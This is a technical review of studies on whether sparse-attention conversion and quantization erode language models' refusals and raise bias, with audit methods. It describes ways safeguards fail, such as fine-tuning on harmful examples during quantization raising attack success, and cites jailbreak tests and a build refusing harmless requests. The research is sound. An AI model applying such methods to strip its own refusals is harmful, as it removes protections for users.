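An auditor who runs the weights may blame sparse attention for a mistake in the code used to run them. On November 17, DeepSeek reported such a mistake in the demonstration code it had published with V3.2-Exp. The model marks each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its queries and keys. The indexer and the main attention pair the numbers differently, and the code had used the wrong pairing in the indexer. DeepSeek warned that this could have made the model perform worse. LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention*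 (2025) shows that other software could run the model from the day of its release, so not everyone would have used the faulty code.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used a hybrid of linear and full attention in MiniMax-Text-01, but its later M2 model, with 230 billion weights, has full attention in all 62 layers. Many people asked why, and Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, replied in a post. The post was public by November 4, 2025, when LMSYS (2025) summarized MiniMax's experience.

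In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun recounts that MiniMax's hybrid had looked as good as full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench, the standard benchmarks at the time. At a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. MiniMax then built a less compute-intensive test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun doesn't know whether the test still predicts real performance in bigger models, or whether the hybrid has other weaknesses nobody has looked for. Harder tasks also need far more computing to give a statistically clear result, and saving computing was the reason for changing the attention.

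MiniMax also tried to convert a model to a mix of full and sliding-window attention by further training, and gave up. The figures below, from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), compare the two versions before instruction training. RULER's word task asks for the most common words in a text, and the translation tasks rely on material in the prompt about an unfamiliar language.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
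|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several lookups, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translation from English | 44.8 | 27.2 |

An auditor who tested only up to 32,000 tokens would have found no loss on RULER. After instruction training, the results were more mixed. The sliding-window version fell from 54.7 to 50.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 32.5 to 21.0 on a simulated telecom help desk. It rose from 62.3 to 67.5 on a simulated shop and from 58.0 to 63.0 on a search benchmark. MiniMax gives no error margins, and the same table shows gains of about five points, so the loss on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence by itself. The losses at 128,000 tokens are much stronger evidence.

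Sun's explanation is that some attention heads learn early in training to fetch information from far back, or to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it, and that further training hardly changes them. A developer could keep full attention for those heads, but Sun thinks identifying them all is nearly impossible. A sliding window stops these heads from reading old tokens, while DeepSeek's indexer can still select those tokens. That may be why DeepSeek's conversion succeeded and MiniMax's failed, even though MiniMax trained on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Nobody has tested this by applying both methods to the same model.

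### Sparse attention in 2026

MiniMax has since adopted sparse attention in M3, a model with about 428 billion weights. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the method as suitable both for new models and for "near-lossless conversion" of trained ones. It also has an indexer and selects 2,048 tokens, but in 16 blocks of 128, always including the block that contains the current token. Different groups of heads can choose different blocks. In the paper's main comparison, which used a model with 109 billion weights trained from scratch, sparse and full attention performed about equally. This supports the design, but it doesn't show how conversion affects the learned behaviour of a model that started with full attention.

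Other engineers are already modifying DeepSeek's version. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), a paper from November, reports how several changes to the indexer affected DeepSeek-V3.2 on three long-text benchmarks, this time with intervals. The settings have labels from 1/2 to 1/32, and the heaviest losses come at 1/32:

| Setting | LongBench | RULER | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −0.3 (−1.9 to +1.3) | −0.9 (−2.4 to +0.1) | −1.6 (−4.8 to +1.6) |
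| 1/32 | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | −8.6 (−11.9 to −5.5) | −29.8 (−38.1 to −21.4) |
| 1/32, distilled | −1.1 (−3.0 to +0.7) | −6.4 (−9.9 to −3.1) | −5.2 (−9.5 to −0.8) |
| 1/32, multi-layer indexer, distilled | −1.3 (−3.2 to +0.5) | −20.4 (−23.2 to −17.5) | −6.7 (−11.5 to −2.4) |

The last row shows a 20-point loss on RULER but no detectable loss on LongBench, one of the benchmarks that misled MiniMax. The 1/4 setting shows no significant loss on any of the three benchmarks, but its LongBench v2 result is compatible with a loss of nearly five points.

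These changes also make the audit harder because V3.2 was itself converted from a full-attention model, V3.1-Terminus. A build with a modified indexer is therefore two conversions away from that model, and small losses at each step can add up even if each build passes a comparison with the one before it.

### Do models without attention represent harm differently?

A paired comparison of a model's refusals before and after conversion would directly test whether its guardrails survive. Three studies from 2026 bear on the question, but none makes that comparison, so their evidence is indirect.

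Changing a model's attention might weaken refusal if refusal depends on attention itself. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared Transformers with models that carry information forward in other ways. These included the recurrent model RWKV-6, the hybrid Zamba2-7B, and Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has a fixed-size memory and no attention.

They began with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers and estimates whether a request is harmful. Two separately trained models use different internal coordinates, so a probe made for one is useless in the other. Bosco and Srinivasan gave both models the same prompts, recorded internal states $x_i$ and $y_i$ for each prompt, and looked for the matrix $R$ that best carries one set onto the other:

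$$\min_R \sum_i \lVert R x_i - y_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I$$

The condition allows $R$ to rotate or reflect the space but not to stretch it. $R$ can therefore match the two models only if they already arrange the prompts in a similar shape, whereas a more flexible mapping might produce a match even if the shapes differed.

The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on a Transformer and rotated into Falcon-Mamba scored 1.00, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. The harmful and harmless requests were matched in wording and length, and a classifier that used only surface features scored 0.54 on them. When the researchers held out the hardest category of requests, the rotated probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78. When they fitted the rotation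 on mismatched prompts, the rotated probe's score fell to 0.33. A probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to RWKV-6 also scored 1.00.

This is good evidence that a model doesn't need attention to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But a model can recognize a harmful request and still not refuse it. The models also came from different developers, who trained them differently. A converted model starts from its source's weights, which should make a shared representation more likely, but conversion training can damage what the two models share.

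In the study, harm was easiest to detect in each layer's output before the model adds it to the running total from earlier layers. The component that produces this output differs between architectures, so a monitor fitted to the source model's internals may stop working after a conversion, even if the refusals haven't changed. An auditor should test the monitor on the converted model and refit it if necessary.

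### Refusal and the weights that conversion keeps

A more hopeful argument is that hybridization replaces attention layers but normally keeps the feed-forward (MLP) layers. If refusal depended mainly on those, most of it might survive.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, took two pairs of models. In each pair, one model had been through safety training and the other, with the same architecture, had not. They copied either the attention weights or the MLP weights from the safety-trained model into its partner. For each of three sets of harmful requests, they kept 30 that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. The table shows how many of the 30 the partner refused after the swap:

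| Model that supplied the weights | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft (Llama) | attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft (Llama) | MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |

In total, copying the MLP weights restored 105 of 180 refusals, and copying the attention weights restored 22. The MLP weights therefore account for more of the effect of safety training. But copying them failed to restore the other 75 refusals, including 26 of 30 for the Llama model on SGXSTest, so they don't account for all of it. Copying the MLP weights can also make a model overcautious. The partner refused 11 of 30 harmless requests with RealSafe's MLP weights and none with RealSafe's attention weights.

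The parts also interact. The researchers added the safety-trained MLP weights in blocks of four layers, starting with the most effective, and in five of six trials adding a block sometimes lowered the number of refusals. Keeping most of these weights therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse most of what it refused before.

Applying these results to hybridization requires two further assumptions, both doubtful. The first is that the MLP weights stay the same, but most recipes end by training the whole model. DeepSeek, for example, trained all the weights on 943.7 billion tokens. The second is that the MLP layers keep receiving inputs like those they were trained on. Zong and colleagues always replaced one working set of full-attention weights with another, but in a conversion the new attention begins as a poor approximation of the old. If the new attention garbles a harmful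 request, an unchanged MLP layer can't respond to it.

### A hybrid among the safest open models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a hybrid can be safe. The researchers tested 32 open models on about 22,000 prompts from five safety datasets and ranked them by how often the most damaging of several attacks on each dataset produced harmful content. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, which mixes linear and full attention, ranked among the three safest, along with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

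The GPT-OSS models use sliding windows in part of their attention, and so does Google's Gemma 3, the third of the three safest model families in the study. All three families use some form of more efficient attention, so such attention does not always make a model unsafe. But this is weak evidence about conversions, because the developers safety-trained these models with the efficient attention already in place. The ranking also lacks a matching full-attention model to compare with Qwen3-Next. An AI judge from Alibaba's own Qwen family decided which answers were harmful, which could have favoured Alibaba's models.

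Li, Zhen and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and training matter more to safety than architecture does. They found that DeepSeek's R1-distilled models were consistently less safe than the Qwen and Llama models they were built on, although distillation did not change the architecture. If so, an auditor of a conversion should worry at least as much about the retraining as about the new attention. Li, Zhen and colleagues also think reasoning improves safety because a model can reconsider before it answers. V3.2-Exp wrote shorter reasoning than V3.1-Terminus on at least three benchmarks, which is another reason its refusals would have been worth checking.

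### Separating the attention from the retraining

To find out why refusals changed, the auditor again needs a control, $M_F$, which is the source model $M$ with the same extra training but full attention. If $M_S$ is the converted model and $g$ the refusal rate, the total change splits into two parts:

$$g(M_S) - g(M) = \big[g(M_S) - g(M_F)\big] + \big[g(M_F) - g(M)\big]$$

Suppose the source refuses 95 percent of harmful requests, the control 92 percent and the converted model 91 percent. Then three of the four lost percentage points came with the extra training and one with the new attention. The developer should change the training text before abandoning the new attention.

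Training the control is practical for a small hybrid that needs a billion tokens. For V3.2-Exp, it would take another 946 billion tokens with full attention, which requires more compute. DeepSeek's design allows a check that takes less compute, because an engineer can change how many tokens the attention selects. An auditor with the weights could run V3.2-Exp twice on the same long prompts, selecting the usual 2,048 tokens in one run and all of them in the other. Both runs would use the same weights, so any difference beyond normal variation would come from the selection. The second run would be an imperfect substitute for $M_F$, because the model never trained with the selection off once its weights had begun to adapt.

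The prompts should include the same requests at several context lengths, for example alone, after 10,000 tokens of ordinary conversation, and after 100,000. They should also include harmless requests, since a build that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The model's reasoning also adds to the context length. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes about 16,000 tokens on an average AIME problem, so even a one-line question can take it well past the point where the indexer starts leaving tokens out.

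## Quantized models that pass one test and fail another

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights, can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests without making its writing worse, so a developer who checks only the writing might miss the change. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 quantized builds of six small models. In nine of the builds, text quality held up while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

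### Nine builds with hidden danger

The models have roughly 1 to 7 billion weights and come from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Thirty-four of the builds use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at levels from about 8 bits (Q8_0) down to about 2 bits (Q2_K). The other 11 use AWQ or GPTQ, the 4-bit methods that Singh compared. Adding one baseline per model makes 51 combinations.

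Kadadekar gave each combination 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. The main quality measure, BERTScore, turns the words of an answer and of a reference answer into vectors and measures how well they match. The safety prompts test refusal, resistance to disguised harmful requests, truthfulness and social bias. A build is a case of hidden danger if

$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} \ge -2 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_{\text{refusal}} \le -10$$

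where each $\Delta$ is the change from the model's baseline in percentage points. These are the nine cases:

| Model | Format | Quality | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
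| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

The refusal changes are all multiples of 1/220, so each build was probably tested on 220 harmful prompts. If so, a build must lose at least 22 refusals to meet the rule, and the two mildest cases each lost 27. A tenth build, Mistral-7B at Q2_K, lost 25 refusals but narrowly missed the label because its quality fell by 2.12 points.

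Seven of the nine cases use AWQ or GPTQ. Both 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B also failed, but they lost quality along with refusals, so a quality check would have caught them. No GGUF build at 4 bits or more met the rule.

### Was it the rounding?

The quality gains in the first two rows are suspicious. Rounding discards information, so there is little reason to expect it to raise quality by eight points, and even less to expect two different methods to raise it by almost the same amount. Something other than rounding may have changed in both builds. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in one program, llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in two others. The decoding settings were the same, but programs can format a prompt differently, and a chat model that receives its prompt in an unfamiliar format may stop refusing. An auditor could check for this with a null conversion, running the unrounded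 model through the AWQ and GPTQ software to see whether its refusals fall too. Kadadekar does not report such a test.

Kadadekar counted refusals both by searching for stock phrases and by using an AI judge, Google's Gemma 3 12B. For one Mistral build, the two methods' refusal rates differed by 65 points. The nine cases appear to come from the phrase search, because the largest change in any GPTQ build was 51.36 points by the judge's counts, not 68.18. By the same counts, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.18 points, which would put the third row of the table below the 10-point line.

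Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers. The two judges agreed on 89.9 percent of them, and Kadadekar reports that no case changed category. That is hard to reconcile with the 8.18 figure, but a loss of 50 points or more is large by either count.

### Why a pooled correlation misleads

Quality and safety can be positively correlated across a group of models but negatively correlated among the builds of each one, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose model A has three builds with quality scores of 60, 62 and 64 and refusal rates of 70, 65 and 60 percent. Model B's builds score 80, 82 and 84 and refuse 95, 90 and 85 percent. Within each model, the correlation between quality and refusal is −1. Across all six builds it is about +0.89, because model B is better at both. A developer who used the pooled figure to choose among model A's builds would pick the one with the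 highest quality score, which refuses least.

Kadadekar calculated the correlation within each model for 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. Every pair was positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. BERTScore and refusal, for example, had a positive correlation in three models and a negative one in the other three.

Mixed signs in all 36 pairs are roughly what noise would produce, because if quality and safety were unrelated, six models would all show the same sign only about once in 32 tries. The result shows that nobody has found a relationship stable enough to replace a safety test, but not that the relationship truly reverses between models.

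### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Safety-trained models often refuse in the same words. In one set of published answers that Kadadekar examined, all 79 refusals by Llama-2-7B-Chat began with the same phrase. Builds that refuse less often also tend to lose this uniformity, so Kadadekar built a warning score from four features of the refusals: the share that use the most common opening, the share with an opening of their own, how evenly the openings are spread, and average length. The score is

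$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in feature $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the study. The weight $w_i$ is larger for features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals.

In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The build scored 0.43, far above the cutoff of 0.10. With that cutoff, 22 of the 45 builds went on to direct safety testing, including the nine hidden-danger cases and the near miss.

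Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff using the same builds, so the perfect record probably overstates the screen's accuracy. Leaving out one build at a time and refitting the weights gave the same result, but this check kept the features and cutoff fixed. A single feature, the share of refusals with a unique opening, caught nine of the ten. More importantly, the screen needs both models' refusals to harmful prompts, and an auditor who has those has already done most of a refusal test.

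Kadadekar also looked for warning signs inside the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Neither uncertainty about the first word of an answer nor changes in the builds' confidence distinguished the dangerous ones. The refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal states on harmful and harmless prompts, barely changed. Its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every build, where 1 means an identical direction. Cosine similarity doesn't measure how strong the signal is or whether later layers act on it, so a build can keep the direction and still stop refusing.

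The neurons that reacted most differently to harmful prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was equally true in builds that kept refusing. With only 11 builds, a correlation had to exceed about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance, so weaker warning signs may have gone undetected.

### Stereotypes and the missing full-precision rate

*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, August 2026), written for a general audience, reports that quantized models still refuse harmful requests and choose the unbiased answer on multiple-choice tests, but volunteer stereotypes in about a quarter of their open-ended answers. One prompt came from a landlord whose student and middle-aged tenants were behind on rent, and it did not ask for a generalization about either group.

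The article drew on a study that Ferrara published as *QuantiBias* (2026). Its main subject was Qwen3.6-27B, tested in eight languages. The first set of results, in percent, looked like this:

| Measure | 16 bits | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Avoids bias, multiple-choice | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Stereotypes, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | not tested | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
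| Stereotypes, Qwen3-8B as judge | not tested | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

What the study shows depends on the two missing figures. If the 16-bit model also gave stereotyped answers a quarter of the time, the multiple-choice test failed to detect a problem that existed before quantization. Ferrara warned in the article that greater compression might not increase bias, but also wrote that compressed models could reach users "measurably more biased", a claim that requires a comparison with the original model.

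In a revised version of the paper, with judging from November 2026, the 16-bit source model gave stereotyped answers 29.5 percent of the time, and its quantized builds 29.9 to 32.1 percent. Quantization therefore added at most 2.6 points, and the margin of error on such a difference would be about 3 points even with 1,600 answers from each build. The tests do have a gap, but nearly all of the stereotyping was already in the source model.

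The new version did find a clear effect of heavy rounding on another test, in which the model must continue an article that opens with a stereotype. The 16-bit Qwen model declined or corrected the stereotype in 85.6 percent of answers. When Ferrara counted only rebuttals that two AI judges agreed on, the builds labelled 8-bit to 3-bit stayed within 2 points of the 16-bit model, while the 2.79-bit build lost 23.4 points.

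Much of that loss came from answers that merely echoed the article's opening, about a quarter of the 2.79-bit build's total, rather than from a change of opinion. Among the answers that did continue the article, rebuttals fell by only about 3 to 5 points, depending on how the answers were judged. The 3-bit build declined 7.5 points less often than the original and corrected the text 7.5 points more often. Its total rebuttal rate therefore stayed the same, but an auditor who counted only refusals would have reported a loss of safety.

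The 1.13-bit model, Bonsai-27B, endorsed stereotypes about 20 points more often than the original. But it is a separate model with its own low-bit design, so we can infer little from this result about the effects of rounding Qwen's weights.

### When the AI judge changes

Kaplan argued that an AI judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same. In Ferrara's first results, the Qwen and Claude judges' rates differed in trend as well as level, which shows how that condition can fail. From 5.24 to 2.79 bits, the Qwen judge's rate rose by about a quarter and the Claude judge's by about an eighth. By 1.13 bits, the Qwen judge's rate had nearly doubled, while the Claude judge's had stopped rising.

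A judge can also change between the two measurements. Ferrara used Google's Gemini as a second judge, via a program that updated itself partway through the study. When Gemini re-scored 150 old answers, it removed the label "endorses a stereotype" from 24 of the 75 that had it. The measured rate of stereotype endorsement for the 16-bit Qwen model with reasoning on fell from 12.5 to 8.5 percent, although its answers had not changed. An auditor should use one version of the judge and score both models' answers in the same batch, in mixed order.

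Labels assigned by a model also need human checks. In a sample of 80 English answers, weighted to represent the whole set, a human annotator labelled 47 percent as rebuttals and Claude labelled 76 percent. The sample contained no answers from the 16-bit model, so it cannot show whether Claude overcounted rebuttals as much for that model as for the quantized ones.

### Following one question at a time

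In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (May 2026), Rath and Maliakkal instead tracked individual questions, using 12,148 items from BBQ, a multiple-choice bias benchmark. Each item describes two people from different social groups and asks a question that the text does not answer, such as which of them was forgetful. The right answer is always that nobody can tell.

The researchers asked three models every question five times at each of five precision levels. They called a question unbiased if the 16-bit model never chose the stereotyped answer, and newly biased if a quantized build chose it at least once in five tries. These are the percentages of unbiased questions that became biased:

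| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 21.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

Questions that start with no stereotyped answers can only gain them, so random variation alone would produce some new bias. The 8-bit builds serve as null conversions and show that this background rate is below 1 percent. The changes at 3 bits are far larger and cannot be sampling noise.

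Rath and Maliakkal's explanation, that quantized models fall back on stereotypes learned in early training, is less well supported. On average, the share of "cannot tell" answers fell from 76.4 to 63.1 percent at 3 bits, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5 to 24.2 percent. The remaining answers, which pick the other person, must therefore have risen from 6.1 to 12.7 percent. Stereotyped answers thus gained 6.7 points and their opposite gained 6.6. A model that replaced some "cannot tell" answers with a random choice between the two people would produce much the same split.

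Answers also improved on questions where the original model had relied on a stereotype. When the original gave a stereotyped answer in all five tries, the 3-bit builds gave one only 70.6 percent of the time. An audit that tracked only the questions the original had answered without bias would therefore exaggerate the harm.

The abstract also overstates how little the damage shows up in ordinary quality measures. It says that at 4 bits, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 3 percent for all three models, but the paper's table gives 2.8 percent for Mistral, 4.0 percent for Qwen and 10.5 percent for Phi. At 3 bits, Phi's perplexity rose by 83 percent, which any developer would notice.

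### An audit of 66 builds

The broadest of these audits is by Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), who published it as *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. Ferrara gives its size as 66 quantized variants, and one version of the paper covers 24 settings. In that version, the researchers rounded Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with four methods and asked 1,067 difficult safety questions. An AI judge found these shares of safe answers, in percent:

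| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit source | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, 2-bit AQLM gave safe answers more often than 4-bit QuIP#, so the number of bits alone is a poor predictor of safety.

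Five linguists labelled answers from a sample of the models by hand and confirmed the main pattern for Llama. They rated 90.6 percent of the source model's answers safe, compared with 90.8 percent for 4-bit QUIK and 78.8 percent for 2-bit QuIP#. With QuIP#, unsafe answers rose from 7.4 to 13.5 percent, and gibberish or repetition rose from 0.7 to 6.3 percent. Gibberish and repetition therefore account for nearly half of the drop in safe answers.

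The study also included a version of Llama altered to remove its refusals. The linguists rated 37.0 percent of its answers unsafe, five times the original's share. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the altered and original models both scored 73.9. The altered model could still pick out safe answers as well as the original, but the test did not measure whether its own answers would be safe.

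### Why the audits disagree about refusal

Refusals collapsed in some of Kadadekar's builds and hardly moved in Ferrara's. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a paper from November 2026, notes that effects on refusal differ in sign between models and methods. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found opposite signs for two 4-bit builds of the same model, Qwen3-4B. The table gives changes in refusals or safe answers, in percentage points:

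| Audit | Model | Build | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | −68.2 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral-7B | QUIK 4-bit | −8.4 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | INT4 | −4.3 |
| Ferrara | Qwen3.6-27B | GGUF 4-bit | −0.1 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | QUIK 4-bit | +0.2 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AWQ | +3.7 |

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Agnihotri and colleagues used 300 prompts per test, so each of their two changes has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points if the prompts are treated as separate samples. Noise of that size cannot explain Kadadekar's largest losses.

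Model size may explain part of the contrast. Kadadekar's worst case is a model with about a billion weights, while Ferrara's main model has 27 billion. But size alone does not explain it, because Kharinaev and colleagues got opposite results from two models of similar size.

The builds' labels also overstate how much the model has been compressed. Ferrara's "4-bit" build averages 5.24 bits per weight because it stores some parts more precisely, and the "2-bit" build averages 2.79. The article for the general public wrongly states that labels understate compression. Anyone comparing audits needs each build's measured size as well as its label.

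Tests can also disagree because auditors count different things as compliance. When Agnihotri and colleagues quantized Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits, an AI judge found that it fulfilled 77.6 percent of unsafe requests, up from 56.7 percent. But the share of incoherent answers to the same prompts also rose, from 3 to 42 percent. When asked for an insult, for example, the 4-bit model gave a rambling, circular answer about insinuation. Much of the apparent rise in compliance may therefore come from incoherent answers that were neither refusals nor harmful. Auditors should put incoherent answers in a separate category, as Kharinaev and colleagues did.

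Sampling settings can also inflate an effect. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists an attack success rate of 0.3 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 42.4 percent for its 4-bit AWQ build. The second figure comes from a test with more random sampling, which makes unusual answers more likely. The original model's rate was already 29.8 percent under that setting, so quantization accounts for 12.6 of the 42.1 points between the two figures.

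The data used during quantization can matter even more. AQLM fine-tunes a model while rounding its weights. Chen and colleagues' 4-bit Llama build had an attack success rate of 18.5 percent when the training data was ten ordinary conversations, and 77.4 percent when it was ten harmful examples. The build trained on harmful examples still scored within about a quarter of a point of the original model's 6.65 on MT-Bench.

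Some audits report relative changes and others report percentage points. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the refusal rate of the medical model Meditron-7B fell from 10.2 to 7.3 percent at 4 bits, which is a relative drop of 28.3 percent but a drop of only 2.9 percentage points. Refusal rates among the study's five unquantized models ranged from 10.2 to 74.9 percent, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of precision. Qwen2.5-7B kept its medical knowledge best but still lost a substantial share of its refusals.

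### Repairing a quantized model

Developers can try to restore what quantization removed. Chen and colleagues use the source model to build a set of preferred and rejected answers, then train the quantized model to favour the preferred ones. They adjust only the weights that matter most to safety, so that the model keeps its other abilities. They report that this restored safety to the source model's level while preserving usefulness. Ferrara cites other researchers who protect the weights most important to bias during rounding. With either method, developers need to compare the new build with the source model on prompts that the repair did not use.

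## Whether the rounding error itself changes refusal

Quantization adds a small error to almost every weight in a model. If refusal is fragile, any errors of that size might disturb it, and a given model's refusal behaviour would shift in the same direction whatever method rounded its weights. If the exact pattern of errors matters, refusal could shift in opposite directions in two 4-bit builds of the same model. Comparing a source model with one build can't separate these explanations. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Ege Kaya tried to separate them by adding other errors of the same size to the same weights.

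### Two ways to test refusal

Kaya used three small chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main conversion used the default 4-bit setting of mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. This setting rounds each weight to the nearest available value, in groups of 64 weights that share a scale. Each source model and its converted version received the same prompts and always picked the most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause any differences between their outputs.

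In the forced-start test, Kaya began the reply to each of 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, taken from a copy of the source model with its refusals removed, and let the model continue. Models do most of their refusing in the first few tokens, so a weakened refusal should be easiest to see in this test. In the free-start test, the models generated their own openings in response to 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around refusals.

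Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data. The plan was in a private repository instead of a public registry, so outsiders have to ask for the repository's history to check the plan's dates.

### How many answers change when nothing much has happened

Rerunning the source model on 100 prompts reproduced every reply exactly. The null conversion, an 8-bit build, predicted ordinary text almost as well as the source. But only 7 to 35 percent of its forced-start replies matched the source's word for word, and the AI judge's label changed on 3.0 to 10.1 percent of prompts. The share of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points in any model. In Qwen2.5-3B, 54 labels changed, about 29 in one direction and 25 in the other, as inferred from the small net shift.

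A changed label on one prompt is very weak evidence of harm. Many forced-start replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so one different early token can change the rest of the reply. At 4 bits, the label changed on 8.0 to 18.5 percent of prompts. But when Kaya turned on random sampling, two runs of the same unconverted model produced different labels on 15.1 percent of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9 percent for Llama. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen found that 18 to 28 percent of 876 harmful prompts got a refusal under some random seeds and temperatures and a compliant answer under others.

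Serving software also adds variation. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured this variation in two hybrid models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Restarting a server, changing the program or batch size, or switching the code that computes linear attention changed between 0 and 0.92 percent of 2,400 decisions. Rounding to 8 bits changed 0.88 to 2.12 percent, and rounding to 4 bits changed 3.50 to 5.79 percent. One 8-bit format was distinguishable from a restart, contrary to the paper's prediction. An 8-bit build is a useful null for the overall rate, but it changes individual decisions.

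The 8-bit build also disturbs the model much less than a 4-bit build. Eight bits divide a range into 255 steps instead of 15, so the rounding errors are about 17 times smaller. Kaya's null result shows that the testing procedure doesn't shift the refusal rate by itself, but not what an arbitrary disturbance of 4-bit size would do, so the study needed further controls.

### One model complies more, another less

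These are the changes in the share of harmful requests that each 4-bit build fulfilled, in percentage points, according to the AI judge:

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start, 562 requests | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start, 400 jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only +6.2 and −10.3 were statistically significant in the main tests.

Because the judge, Qwen2.5-14B, was itself a 4-bit model, Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which build had produced each reply. For each model, the sample contained every pair in which the judge had called only one reply harmful, plus 25 random pairs in which it had called both replies harmful and 25 in which it had called both harmless. Kaya then weighted each pair by the number of prompts it represented.

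By the hand labels, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was +19.4 points, three times the judge's figure, with a 95 percent interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The size of the shift is much less certain than its direction. In the 101 pairs where the judge had labelled the two replies differently, Kaya found 34 where only the 4-bit reply was harmful and 9 where only the source's was. That difference of 25 is strong evidence about the direction, but it contributes only 25/562, or 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from the 50 random pairs. Each random pair from the group that the judge called harmless stands for nearly 16 prompts, so relabelling one reply could move the estimate by 2.8 points.

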